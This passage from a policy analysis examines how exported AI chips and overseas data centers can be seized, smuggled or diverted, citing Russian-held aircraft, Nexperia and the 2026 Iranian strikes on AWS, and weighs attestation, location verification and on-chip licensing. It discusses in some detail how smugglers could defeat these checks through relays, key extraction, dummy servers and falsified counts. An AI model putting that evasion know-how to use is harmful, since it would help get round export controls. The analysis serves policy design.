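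This deterrent weakens as chips accumulate. After four years at the planned rate, the country would hold two million chips, and the next shipment would matter less. The deterrent fails entirely if Washington has already stopped shipments over another dispute, because the host then has no future shipments to lose. Russia's airlines were in that position in 2022.

### The aircraft that stayed in Russia

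When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian airlines were flying more than 400 aircraft, worth about $10 billion, that belonged to foreign leasing companies. The European Union gave the lessors until March 28 to end the leases. A Russian ban on exporting aircraft took effect on March 10, and four days later President Putin signed a law that let airlines put foreign-owned planes on the Russian register and keep flying them.

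Russia's transport minister said that the country lost 78 aircraft that were outside its borders. AerCap, the largest lessor, recovered 22 of its 135 planes in Russia and wrote off about $2.7 billion. It later got much of the money back, including $645 million from a Russian insurer in 2023 and a London court award of about $1 billion against its own insurers in June 2025. Most of the planes, however, remained in Russia.

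Russian airlines also kept flying. They carried about 111 million passengers in 2021, 95 million in 2022 and again about 111 million in 2024. They stripped some planes for parts and bought other parts through middlemen. Reuters examined customs records in 2023 and found that at least $1.2 billion of aircraft parts had reached Russian airlines in just over a year, despite the sanctions. The newest planes had the most trouble. The newspaper *Kommersant* reported in October 2024 that 34 of the country's 66 Airbus A320neo and A321neo jets were idle, largely because of their engines.

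Much of this also applies to chips. Legal title gave the owners little protection once the planes were in Russia, and the lack of support degraded the fleet but did not ground it. The order of events also matters, since Russia kept the planes after Europe had already cut off supply.

The comparison with leased aircraft is imperfect. Some differences make seized chips easier to keep using than seized planes, and others make them harder to use or less valuable. Aircraft have to satisfy safety inspectors, and an airline that neglects an engine may kill 200 people, whereas if a neglected chip fails, someone can restart the job. A foreign court can also hold a plane that lands abroad, while a chip can do all its work inside one building. But chips are out of date in about five years, while planes last for 25 or more, so a government that seizes chips has less time to use them. Russian airlines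 also already had pilots and mechanics for the planes they leased, whereas under operator custody many of the people who know how to run the machines are in another country.

### Seven weeks at Nexperia

A foreign owner can lose control of a company without outright confiscation, even in a country like the Netherlands, which has working courts and is not hostile to business. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law that no minister had used before to take the power to block or reverse decisions at Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. He justified this by the risk that Nexperia's technology and production would leave Europe. A court in Amsterdam separately suspended the Chinese chief executive and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an administrator, though Wingtech remained the owner.

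Nexperia makes more than 100 billion simple chips a year for products including cars and appliances. About 70 percent of them went through packaging plants in China. On October 4 China banned exports from those plants. Managers at the Chinese subsidiary then told their staff they did not have to follow instructions from outside, and the Dutch head office stopped sending silicon to the subsidiary. Carmakers ran short of parts, and Honda halted a factory in Mexico.

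China began to allow exports again in November, and on November 19 the Dutch minister suspended his seven-week-old order as a gesture of good will. The court's measures remained in place, and in February 2026 the judges ordered a full investigation and left the chief executive suspended.

The Netherlands is a wealthy democracy with a good reputation among investors, yet it used emergency powers when it distrusted a foreign owner. A host's friendliness and respect for law therefore reduce the risk that it will take control of a data center, but do not eliminate that risk. The Dutch government could give orders only in the Netherlands. Likewise, a government that appoints an administrator to run a data center gains no authority over the engineers in Seattle who maintain the data center's software.

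But Nexperia depended on goods crossing a border every week, and China could stop them with one order. A data center that already has its chips mainly needs electricity and cooling, which the host can supply. An American cutoff would hurt the host within days if its ministries relied on the operator's software, but much more slowly if the host only wanted to run its own models.

### The attacks of 2026

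In the first known case of an American cloud operator losing data centers to a state, that state was a neighbor of the host countries, and nobody took the chips.

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, Iran fired at several Gulf countries. On March 1, its drones damaged three data centers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. According to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026), drones "directly struck" two in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged the third, in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which advises data center owners, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud company of this size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. AWS described structural damage, power loss and, in places, water damage from firefighting.

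Cloud companies prepare for accidents by dividing each region into separate "availability zones", so that if one fails, the others keep running. The UAE region had three zones, and the strikes took out two at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this defeated the usual backup arrangements. Engineers had planned for fires and power cuts, which rarely hit two zones at once, but an enemy can deliberately attack several together.

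More attacks followed. Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) reported a second disruption in late March. Another strike hit Bahrain in early April, a day after Iran's Revolutionary Guards had threatened Microsoft, Google and Apple, according to Reuters' *Amazon's cloud business in Bahrain damaged in Iran strike, FT reports*. On July 21 the Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Bahrain said it had intercepted the attack, and International Business Times' *Iran Claims Cruise Missile Strike Amazon Data Infrastructure In Bahrain* (2026) noted that the region's service had been down since March, so the outage could not confirm a hit. Just Security treats the July attack as a hit. Egypt Independent (2026) mentions satellite images of extensive damage, though earlier strikes could have caused some of it.

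The outage lasted far longer than the fires. On April 30 AWS said recovery would take months more, and it suspended billing, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). The database company MongoDB warned customers that work in Bahrain could not be changed, moved or backed up, and its *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) still carried the warning in September. On September 15 AWS said it had "exhausted every option" for restoring data that customers had kept only in Bahrain, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, adds that AWS also lost the data in one of its three UAE zones and plans to replace the damaged equipment. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones*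 (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what even the multi-zone services could withstand.

For export control, a destroyed chip is better than a stolen one. But a drone rarely destroys everything in a building, so someone has to go through the wreckage, match serial numbers and decide which servers are scrap. If a strike wrecks 200 servers of eight chips each and a dishonest technician reports 220, the 160 missing chips appear to have been destroyed in the strike. An operator should ask for the remains of every chip it writes off, and BIS should ask to see the list of those chips.

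### Effects on investment

The UAE's planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi will probably become a network of sites around the country, four people familiar with the plans told Reuters (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). Officials were considering underground buildings, air defenses and sites inside mountains for military data. The first phase, a $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE, was expected to go ahead with extra protection. Iran had threatened it in an April video that showed its location, near an air base that hosts American troops. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

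Just Security estimates that war would probably push returns on data centers in the UAE below American ones. The estimate assumes a six-month delay, 10 percent higher construction costs (excluding computers) and war insurance at 0.5 percent of the investment each year, or $150 million a year on a $30 billion project. These assumptions, which Just Security calls relatively conservative, don't have to be very accurate to support the conclusion, because the Gulf's advantage in speed was small. Before the war, the UAE took about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data center, only about two months less than the United States.

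Others think the damage to Gulf plans is overstated. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, argues that it is misguided to see the strikes as the end of the region's AI ambitions and that Iran failed to achieve its aims. Combs (2026), in *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region*, reports that speakers at a forum said major companies "aren't going to walk away". AWS's plan to rebuild supports this view. But companies that have already invested billions in the region have a strong incentive to sound confident, and where they build their next sites will be a better test.

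### Does an American site deter anyone?

One argument for operator custody is that a government will hesitate to seize a building full of American property, because doing so would bring it into conflict with the US government as well as a cloud company. War on the Rocks compares American-backed data centers to military bases, which provide protection partly through their presence. The threat of US retaliation is somewhat credible in the UAE's case, because the country relies on American military support and has agreed to invest in American data centers, and Washington could freeze those investments.

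I expect this to work against a government that wants to stay on good terms with the United States, but such a government is also the least likely to seize anything. It is less effective against a government that has just come to power in a coup or is already under American sanctions.

American operation seems to have made data centers more of a target for the host's enemies. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they attacked Amazon because it supported the US military. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that American ties and military uses turned Gulf data centers into targets. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense institute RUSI, adds that such strikes let Iran hurt America's allies and use up their air defenses. The United States retaliated, and Egypt Independent reports that it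 attacked an Iranian data center. If the July strike took place, retaliation did not protect Bahrain for long.

It isn't clear that the buildings were doing any military work. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) points out that the Pentagon runs some of its systems on the same commercial clouds as banks and taxi apps. But American rules generally keep military data in the United States or on military bases, and the legal scholars Georgia Tech quotes knew of no special permission to move it to the Gulf. Under the law of armed conflict, which Just Security says governed the strikes, a civilian building becomes a lawful target only if it contributes to military action. Whether these buildings did so may have mattered less to Iran, which could attack the operator for what the company did elsewhere.

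A Singaporean or Emirati operator might have been attacked too, since Iran also hit targets with no American connection. But the strikes do show that American ownership does not always keep a site safe.

Measures that protect a data center from Iranian attack may also make it easier for the host country to seize. A data center inside a mountain, behind Emirati interceptors and next to the host's military computers, is hard to hit with a drone, but the Emirati armed forces also control the only road in.

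## What chip-level safeguards guarantee

An H100 runs for anyone who supplies electricity and software, including a smuggler or a government that seizes it. Attestation, location verification and on-chip licensing could prevent unauthorized use, or at least reveal it.

Think tanks developed many of the ideas for chip-level safeguards before 2025. RAND researchers studied on-chip licensing, and the Center for a New American Security made its proposals in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024). The idea of locating a chip by timing its replies comes largely from *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

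### Attestation

Suppose an export official wants to check a chip in Johor. The procedure has four steps:

1. The official's computer sends the chip a random number that nobody has used before.
2. The chip reduces its settings and its firmware (the low-level software that controls it) to short codes, which change if anyone alters the originals.
3. The chip signs the random number and the codes with a secret key that its maker built into it.
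4. The official's computer checks the signature against a certificate in which the maker vouches for that chip's key. It also compares the codes with those of approved firmware.

The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old report, and the certificate prevents the owner from inventing a chip.

Nvidia's H100s and its newer Blackwell chips can already produce reports on their firmware and on whether they are in a mode that protects customers' data. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) points out that these reports don't cover location. They also don't identify the customer, so a front company and a hospital that rent the same chip would get identical reports.

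Attestation would have helped against the smugglers who allegedly set out dummy servers for inspectors, because a dummy can't produce a chip's signature. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) suggest in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that inspectors screen serial numbers first and then have powered-on chips attest by signing a challenge. But if the inspector sends the challenge over the building's network, someone could forward it to the real chip in Shenzhen and return a genuine signature. To rule this out, the inspector has to connect directly to the server or time the reply.

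Researchers have broken attestation with physical attacks, so someone who holds a chip may be able to forge its reports. The reports are therefore good evidence when the threat is a remote hacker or a careless operator, but much weaker evidence once a hostile government has the chip in a laboratory. If each chip has its own key, a thief with 16,000 chips would have to extract 16,000 keys, though the work would probably get faster with practice.

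Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying chips by small physical differences between them instead of by stored keys. The method re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests. Those tests don't show whether it could tell millions of chips apart or whether a thief could imitate a fingerprint.

### Location verification

GPS is unreliable for locating chips because satellite signals often can't get through data center walls and an attacker can fake them, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. Timing-based checks work indoors. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes.

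Signals in glass fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond. The challenge and the reply both have to cover the distance, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 km:

distance in km ≤ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

Suppose BIS has licensed a chip for a data center near Kuala Lumpur, and the landmark is in Singapore, about 310 km away. If the chip replies within 5 milliseconds, it is within 500 km of Singapore. Guangzhou, in southern China, is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be there.

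| Round-trip time to Singapore | Farthest the chip can be | Could it be in Kuala Lumpur? | Could it be in Guangzhou? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | No | No |
| 5 ms | 500 km | Yes | No |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | Yes | Yes |

The 5-millisecond reply doesn't prove that the chip is in Kuala Lumpur, since the chip could also be in Singapore itself or in Sumatra. A reply within 1 millisecond to a second landmark in Kuala Lumpur would put the chip within 100 km of that city.

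A slow reply proves very little, because the chip may be far away, the network may be busy, or the owner may be delaying the reply on purpose. Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could route traffic indirectly to obscure a chip's location. The detour would fool a system that treated every slow reply as a sign of distance, but it can't make the chip look closer than it is. Officials can work around ordinary congestion by repeating the request and keeping the fastest reply, because one reply within 5 milliseconds is enough to rule out Guangzhou.

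Suppose a smuggler takes the chip to Guangzhou and leaves a computer in Kuala Lumpur to respond in its place. The computer doesn't have the key, so it must relay the challenge to Guangzhou and wait for the signature. Guangzhou is about 2,500 km away, so the relay adds at least 25 milliseconds by fiber. Radio would shorten the delay somewhat, since its signals travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond. The strict limit on the chip's distance is therefore 150 km per millisecond of round trip instead of 100. Even by that limit, a 5-millisecond reply means the chip is within 750 km of Singapore.

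If a smuggler can copy the key out of a chip, the location check fails, because a computer in Kuala Lumpur can sign the reply in a few milliseconds while the chip works in Guangzhou. Someone who takes over the landmark server that times the replies doesn't need the key, because they can report any response time they like. Using several landmarks under separate management would protect against a takeover of one landmark, but not against a stolen key.

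Timing is less useful close to a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a landmark there would have to receive a reply within about 1 millisecond to rule out a move across the border. That millisecond includes the time the chip takes to sign the reply. Officials could subtract a known signing time, but only if the owner cannot make the chip sign faster.

Timing also can't locate a chip that is switched off. Avellar and Grunewald note that the method reveals little about where chips are while they are being shipped or warehoused. BIS would need a registry of which chips should be responding and would have to decide how long a chip may go without responding before someone visits.

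In another approach, which a source describes in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, machines that normally sit together check for one another. If a thief takes one server out of 2,000, the other 1,999 report it missing. The check doesn't reveal where the machines are, so it detects nothing if a thief moves the whole cluster together.

### Tests and simulations

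Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of timing-based verification has already worked on H100s. The prototype shows that an existing chip can send a signed reply that a landmark can time, but it doesn't show how well the method would resist an owner trying to cheat.

Rajaraman and colleagues examined the relay problem. Their design puts a 5G radio inside the chip's package, so the reply doesn't pass through the owner's operating system or network equipment. A licensed carrier, not the chip's owner, runs a private 5G cell at the data center. The researchers simulated 20 cells with 1,000 checks each and rejected any reply slower than 99.9 percent of honest ones.

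On ordinary 5G, the gap between the fastest honest reply and this cutoff was 39 milliseconds, because a device may have to wait up to 10 milliseconds for its turn to send. On a fast industrial version of 5G, the gap was only 2.6 milliseconds. The smaller gap left a smuggler much less time to hide a relay:

| Length of relay | Checks that caught it, ordinary 5G | Checks that caught it, fast 5G |
|---|---|---|
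| 250 km | 0.1% | 98.8% |
| 1,000 km | 0.4% | 100% |
| 2,000 km | 100% | 100% |

The 0.1 percent in the first row is no better than the rate at which the system rejects honest chips, so ordinary 5G did not detect a 250 km relay. These results are for one chip on an otherwise idle simulated cell. A real site would have thousands of chips behind metal racks, and Rajaraman and colleagues do not claim their numbers would hold there. The design also needs new chips and a new radio cell at every site, so it does not help with H100s already abroad.

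Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied whether timing is worth the money. They judged five kinds of location check on whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and timing passed (Tavenner, 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*). They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, in which inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing did. This is strong evidence that the result doesn't depend on one particular assumption about costs or smuggling rates, though a mistake in the model itself would affect every scenario. The researchers still thought that timing had serious limitations and wanted inspectors to follow up its findings.

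### On-chip licensing

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a type of on-chip license that unlocks a set amount of computation. Once the chip has used that amount, it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until the operator gets a new license.

A sample license in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) allows one chip to run for 10¹⁵ clock cycles. An H100 runs at roughly 1.7 billion cycles a second, so the license would last about a week. To request a license, the operator sends the licensing authority a random number generated by the chip. The authority checks its records, for example to see whether anyone has reported the chip stolen, then signs a license valid only for that chip and that number. The chip checks the signature with a public key stored inside it and starts work. A thief who reads the public key can't use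 it to forge a license, because the key only verifies signatures.

The operator applies for the next license a day or two before the current one expires, so the chip can run without interruption. If the authority refuses, the chip keeps running until the current license expires, then stops. This doesn't require a "stop" command, so it works even if a host government has cut the network cables.

The length of the license determines how much computing a thief gets. If a government seizes 16,000 H100s just after the operator has renewed weekly licenses, it gets about 2.7 million chip-hours, nearly as many as DeepSeek reported using to train its V3 model. Daily licenses would reduce that to 384,000 chip-hours, but a licensing outage of more than a day would then stop the site.

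If a single circuit checks a chip's license, an attacker with the chip in a laboratory can concentrate on that circuit. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks through the chip. Each block controls a simple but essential operation and disables it without recent authorization. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. The authorization resets to zero when the chip powers on, so a smuggler who unplugs a server to move it loses any authorization that remained. A power cut has the same effect on an honest operator, who would have to renew thousands of licenses at once.

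Whoever holds the signing key can keep any chip running, stolen or not. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* gives the key to the regulator, which for American exports would presumably be BIS. An employee who copied the key could sell licenses to smugglers. Requiring signatures from both BIS and Nvidia would prevent that, but would let either of them shut down a site by refusing to sign. Accepting a signature from either one would make shutdowns harder to abuse but stolen keys more dangerous. The operator could instead hold the key and refuse renewals after a seizure, but a dishonest operator could then license chips it had sold to smugglers.

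### What existing chips can do

| Safeguard | On existing chips | With new software or firmware | With new hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Signed reports on identity and firmware | Routine checks of every chip an operator owns | Keys that are harder to extract |
| Location verification | H100 prototype, Nvidia's own software | Fast signed replies to a network of landmarks | A radio inside the chip's package |
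| On-chip licensing | H100s run without a license | License checks that a skilled owner might remove | Security blocks throughout the chip |

The guarantee in the middle column is the cheapest to provide. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that firmware for timing-based checks would cost under $1 million and a landmark network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The upper figure equals about 13 days' rent from one typical site. They think such checks could be in use within about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also rates the method as highly feasible, but estimates that it would take two to four years.

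Adding a firmware safeguard to chips already abroad depends on their owner installing it. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* estimated that, in the best case, a firmware update could bring licensing to existing chips within 12 months, while a more robust hardware version would take two to four years. The owner may also be able to reinstall the old firmware. H100s appear to have some protection against this, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says it is probably too weak, in which case secure licensing would need new chips.

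Nvidia has made the most progress with software. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a free tool that lets customers monitor their chips and can indicate which country they are in. It was optional at first. By early November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly had to join the monitoring program to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia extended the requirement to "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States on November 30, the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to appear before Congress.

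Fleet Intelligence combines reports from the servers with the time their messages take to arrive, and it covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That would fill about six typical data centers. The operator installs the software and, as Rajaraman and colleagues point out, can also disable or remove it. A smuggler who has all the chips he wants can therefore delete it, but a company that wants more chips has a good reason to leave it running. If Nvidia has sold such a company 5,000 chips and only 4,000 report, Nvidia can ask about the other 1,000.

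As Martin describes it, the new requirement doesn't apply to American cloud companies. Nvidia may therefore learn more about where a small Malaysian operator's chips are than about where a nearby American competitor's are.

### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress that would require location verification. It called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

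Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, says that Nvidia told him something different. In November 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that when he raised chip tracking in technical discussions, Nvidia's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays the interview and adds that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. Foster, who designed computer chips as a physicist, had told Reuters in 2025 that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's products. Independent experts agreed, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*.

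Foster has an obvious interest in whether Nvidia can track its chips, and he says the company never put anything in writing. But Nvidia's public statements do little to contradict him. When MIT Technology Review asked in October whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling, Nvidia replied that governments and the media had found "insignificant diversion" of its products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). That reply is about whether tracking is needed, and it is doubtful, since Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

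The November 30 announcement is better evidence than either side's remarks. Nvidia requires customers to run software that uses timing, so it can hardly regard timing as infeasible. The association could still be right about a stricter requirement. Locating a cooperative customer's chips is much easier than building a system that can withstand a determined smuggler with a laboratory, and nobody has publicly shown that such a system works.

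Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* also objects that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale, and that a chip's location means little without knowing who is using it, since the user of a chip in Singapore could be an American company or an intermediary with Chinese ties. The second objection is correct, and better timing won't resolve it. The first is weaker, because BIS doesn't need to follow chips minute by minute. A few short messages a day from each chip would be a trivial load for any data center.

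The work would be in following up failed checks. If a million chips are abroad and one in a thousand fails its checks each week for innocent reasons, BIS would get 1,000 false leads a week. It would have to ignore most single failures and look for groups of chips that stop responding together.

### False shutdowns

Wrongly shutting down a chip can stop a customer's work, which is worse than wasting an inspector's afternoon on a false lead. Rajaraman and colleagues replayed their simulated location checks under a rule that permanently disables a chip after one failure. The rule disabled 9 of 20 honest chips on ordinary 5G and 11 of 20 on the fast version. Their cutoff rejects about one honest reply in 1,000, so an honest chip has a 63 percent chance of failing at least once in 1,000 checks (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

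The revised design replaces the permanent lock with a short license, called a lease, that the chip renews each time it passes a check. A chip that fails stops only until it next passes, and the system flags a chip for investigation if it fails at least 9 of its last 1,000 checks. The system flagged none of the 20 honest chips, and none of them stopped for more than one check. It flagged all 20 chips behind a 100 km relay, after a median of 374 checks, but only 14 of 20 behind a 50 km relay.

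Twenty chips are too few to show much about a real site. If chips that should pass fail one check in 1,000, about 16 of a site's 16,000 chips would fail each round of checks, and any one failure could stop a training job that uses them all. A license that lasts for three checks largely fixes this, because a chip would have to fail three times in a row to lose it. If failures are independent, that would happen somewhere on the site about once in 60,000 rounds.

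Failures often aren't independent, though. A cut cable or a broken licensing server makes every chip fail at once, so licenses have to last longer than any ordinary outage. An authority could reduce the damage further by slowing unlicensed chips instead of stopping them.

### Misuse and foreign trust

Even if the technology never failed by accident, someone could deliberately misuse it. A government that can refuse licenses for a seized data center can also refuse them for an ally's data center during a trade dispute. Criminals or a foreign state could attack the licensing servers and hold every chip that depends on them to ransom. Nvidia opposes such controls under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

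One reply is that two of the three safeguards, attestation and location verification, don't need a disabling power because they only produce information, and officials still have to decide what to do with it. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* defends the bill this way and says that it "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the text it quotes only bars reading the bill as *requiring* a mechanism that could hinder the chip's functions, which would leave a company free to add one. Foster does want a disabling power, and he plans to introduce a separate bill in 2027 under which advanced chips would need a valid license before they could connect.

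Congress could list the only grounds for refusing a license, such as a reported theft or seizure, and let the operator appeal to a court while the chips keep running. This would restrain American officials who respect the law, but a foreign buyer may reasonably worry that an official will ignore it or that Congress will change the list. Sharing the power to sign licenses with the host country would reassure the buyer more, but it would make licensing useless if the host seized the chips, because the host could then sign for them itself.

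In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator called Nvidia to a meeting over "serious security issues" with its H20 chip. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator as saying that "US AI experts" had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and shut down remotely. At the time, Washington was only discussing such features. American companies can therefore lose foreign trust even if they don't build chips with a way to disable them remotely, though building one in would give the accusation much more force.

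Nvidia could address part of the concern by publishing the design of its location checks, so that buyers' engineers could confirm that a reply contains the chip's identity and a signature but no customer data. It has no comparable way to reassure buyers about licensing, because the purpose of licensing is to make it possible to stop the chip.

How much an on-chip license would reduce a buyer's trust depends on what the buyer has now. A Malaysian hospital that rents from Microsoft already relies on a company that can close its account. YTL owns its chips and would be giving up some control over them, but it might accept an on-chip license if that made BIS more likely to grant the export licenses it now needs.

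## Custody and chip-level safeguards compared at one site

This comparison uses a hypothetical data center that draws 100 megawatts and holds 50,000 H100-class chips in 6,250 servers, the low end of what CSIS estimated for the site that Khazna was building for Microsoft in Ajman. The illustrative calculations below help identify the assumptions that matter most, but they don't predict how often such a site would fail.

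One of four arrangements protects the site:

- American custody: an American cloud company runs the site, screens the customers and keeps the encryption keys abroad. It counts the chips every six months, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's withdrawn standard required.
- Attestation and location checks: once a day, each chip sends a signed, timed reply to landmark servers that the operator doesn't control. The operator has no other duties.
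- On-chip licensing: a US authority gives each chip a license for 30 days of running and spreads the expiry dates evenly. Again, the operator has no other duties. H100s run without a license, so this arrangement needs modified chips.
- Export-license conditions: a local company runs the site. It has promised BIS to screen its customers and count the chips every six months, but it has little in the United States to lose.

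This section measures loss in chip-days, where a chip-day is one chip running for one day. DeepSeek's reported training run for its V3 model took about 117,000 chip-days.

| Failure | American custody | Attestation and location checks | On-chip licensing | Local operator under export-license conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff remove 500 chips | Detects at the next count, if the count is true | Detects in about a day, if someone follows up | Prevents use, if no accomplice gets new licenses | Detects at the next count, if the count is true |
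| A barred customer uses a shell company | Detects, if the operator traces the owners | Misses, because the chips behave normally | Misses, because renewals continue | Detects, if the operator is willing to lose the rent |
| An insider copies model weights | Limits, if no one person has both the keys and a fast way out | Misses, unless the weights stay encrypted in use | Misses, because the chips keep their licenses | Limits, on the same condition, if the keys are out of the host's reach |
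| The host government seizes the site | Limits the loss of data if the keys are abroad, but not of chips | Misses, because the chips haven't moved | Limits use to about 750,000 chip-days, if the lock holds | Misses, unless the operator can wipe the data |
| The operator conceals a breach | Misses, unless an employee or outsider reveals it | Detects missing chips if nobody can copy their keys, but misses the rest | Misses, if the operator requests the licenses | Misses, unless an employee or outsider reveals it |

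American and local operators rate similarly in this comparison. A local company can count chips and investigate customers as competently as Microsoft can, and BIS could require it to keep its keys abroad. The case for preferring the American company is that it is more exposed to penalties from American courts.

### Five hundred missing chips

Five hundred chips are 1 percent of the site's total. If staff steal that many at a random time and the operator counts truthfully every 182.5 days, the next count comes about 91 days later on average. The thieves therefore get about 45,500 chip-days of unnoticed use (500 × 91), or 40 percent of the chip-days used in the DeepSeek run.

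Thieves could remove the chips gradually instead of carrying out 63 servers in one night. If 5 percent of the chips fail each year, about 48 leave for repair or disposal every week. A technician who reported twice the true number of faults could remove 500 good chips in about ten weeks, and the records would look as if the site had received a bad batch of chips.

A daily location check reduces the delay to about a day and the unnoticed use to about 500 chip-days, provided someone reads the alarms. Thieves have no reason to let a stolen chip respond from Shenzhen, so a missing response triggers the alarm. But broken chips also fail to respond, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* calls the failure rate in large clusters "non-negligible". If officials wait 30 days to see whether an unresponsive chip comes back from repair, unnoticed use rises to 15,000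 chip-days.

Over three years, 500 stolen chips can supply 547,500 chip-days, whether the operator notices the theft on the first day or the ninety-first, because discovering the theft doesn't recover the chips. An early alarm still helps because the police may find the truck, and the operator can dismiss the technician before he steals another 500.

On-chip licensing could reduce the three-year figure, because unplugging the chips erases their remaining licenses and the thieves would need new ones. But an accomplice in the operator's office could request them in the operator's name, and the authority would see 50,000 ordinary requests for 50,000 chips. If a count exposed the theft after 91 days and the licenses had 15 days left on average, the thieves would get 53,000 chip-days (500 chips × 106 days). If nobody exposed the theft, they could keep renewing the licenses for three years.

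### False inventories

Each false count delays detection by another 182.5 days, which adds about 91,000 chip-days of unnoticed use. After two false counts in a row, unnoticed use averages 228,000 chip-days, five times the average with an honest operator.

In the dummy-server case, New York prosecutors allege that a server count was faked on a large scale. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer, and many of them went on to China in unmarked boxes. The defendants allegedly set out thousands of dummies for the manufacturer's compliance team. The team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). That is a third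 as many as the imaginary site holds. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, a camera recorded a Taiwanese broker, Ting-Wei Sun, and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers.

Sun has pleaded guilty, and Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the manufacturer, Super Micro, denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Prosecutors have not charged the company.

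The servers belonged to a foreign buyer, so the case is mainly evidence about the local operator in the table. But it also raises a concern about American custody, because prosecutors accuse a senior executive of an American company of deceiving its compliance staff. Managers in Seattle could be deceived in the same way and unknowingly send BIS a false count.

Attestation would expose the dummy chips. The operator could still report 500 missing chips as broken, but it would have to explain where they were. If thieves can copy the chips' keys, however, they can forge the replies that attestation relies on, and officials might trust those replies more than they would trust a spreadsheet.

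Location checks can't detect a breach that leaves the chips in place. If managers discover that a customer is a front and keep quiet, every chip will still reply on time. A licensing authority has a little more power. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) proposed withholding a chip's license if its user refuses to take part in a legally required check. The authority could use this threat to get inspectors into the building, but it would first need a reason to send them.

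An employee could give it that reason. An employee of an American company can report managers to an agency that can prosecute those managers. An employee of the local company can also tell BIS, but BIS may be able to do little more than deny the company future chips.

### The customer behind the shell company

Suppose the shell company rents 2,000 chips and the operator takes a year to find out who owns the company. The company gets 730,000 chip-days, 16 times what the thieves of 500 chips get before a truthful count. None of the chips has moved, their firmware is unaltered, and the operator has renewed every license properly.

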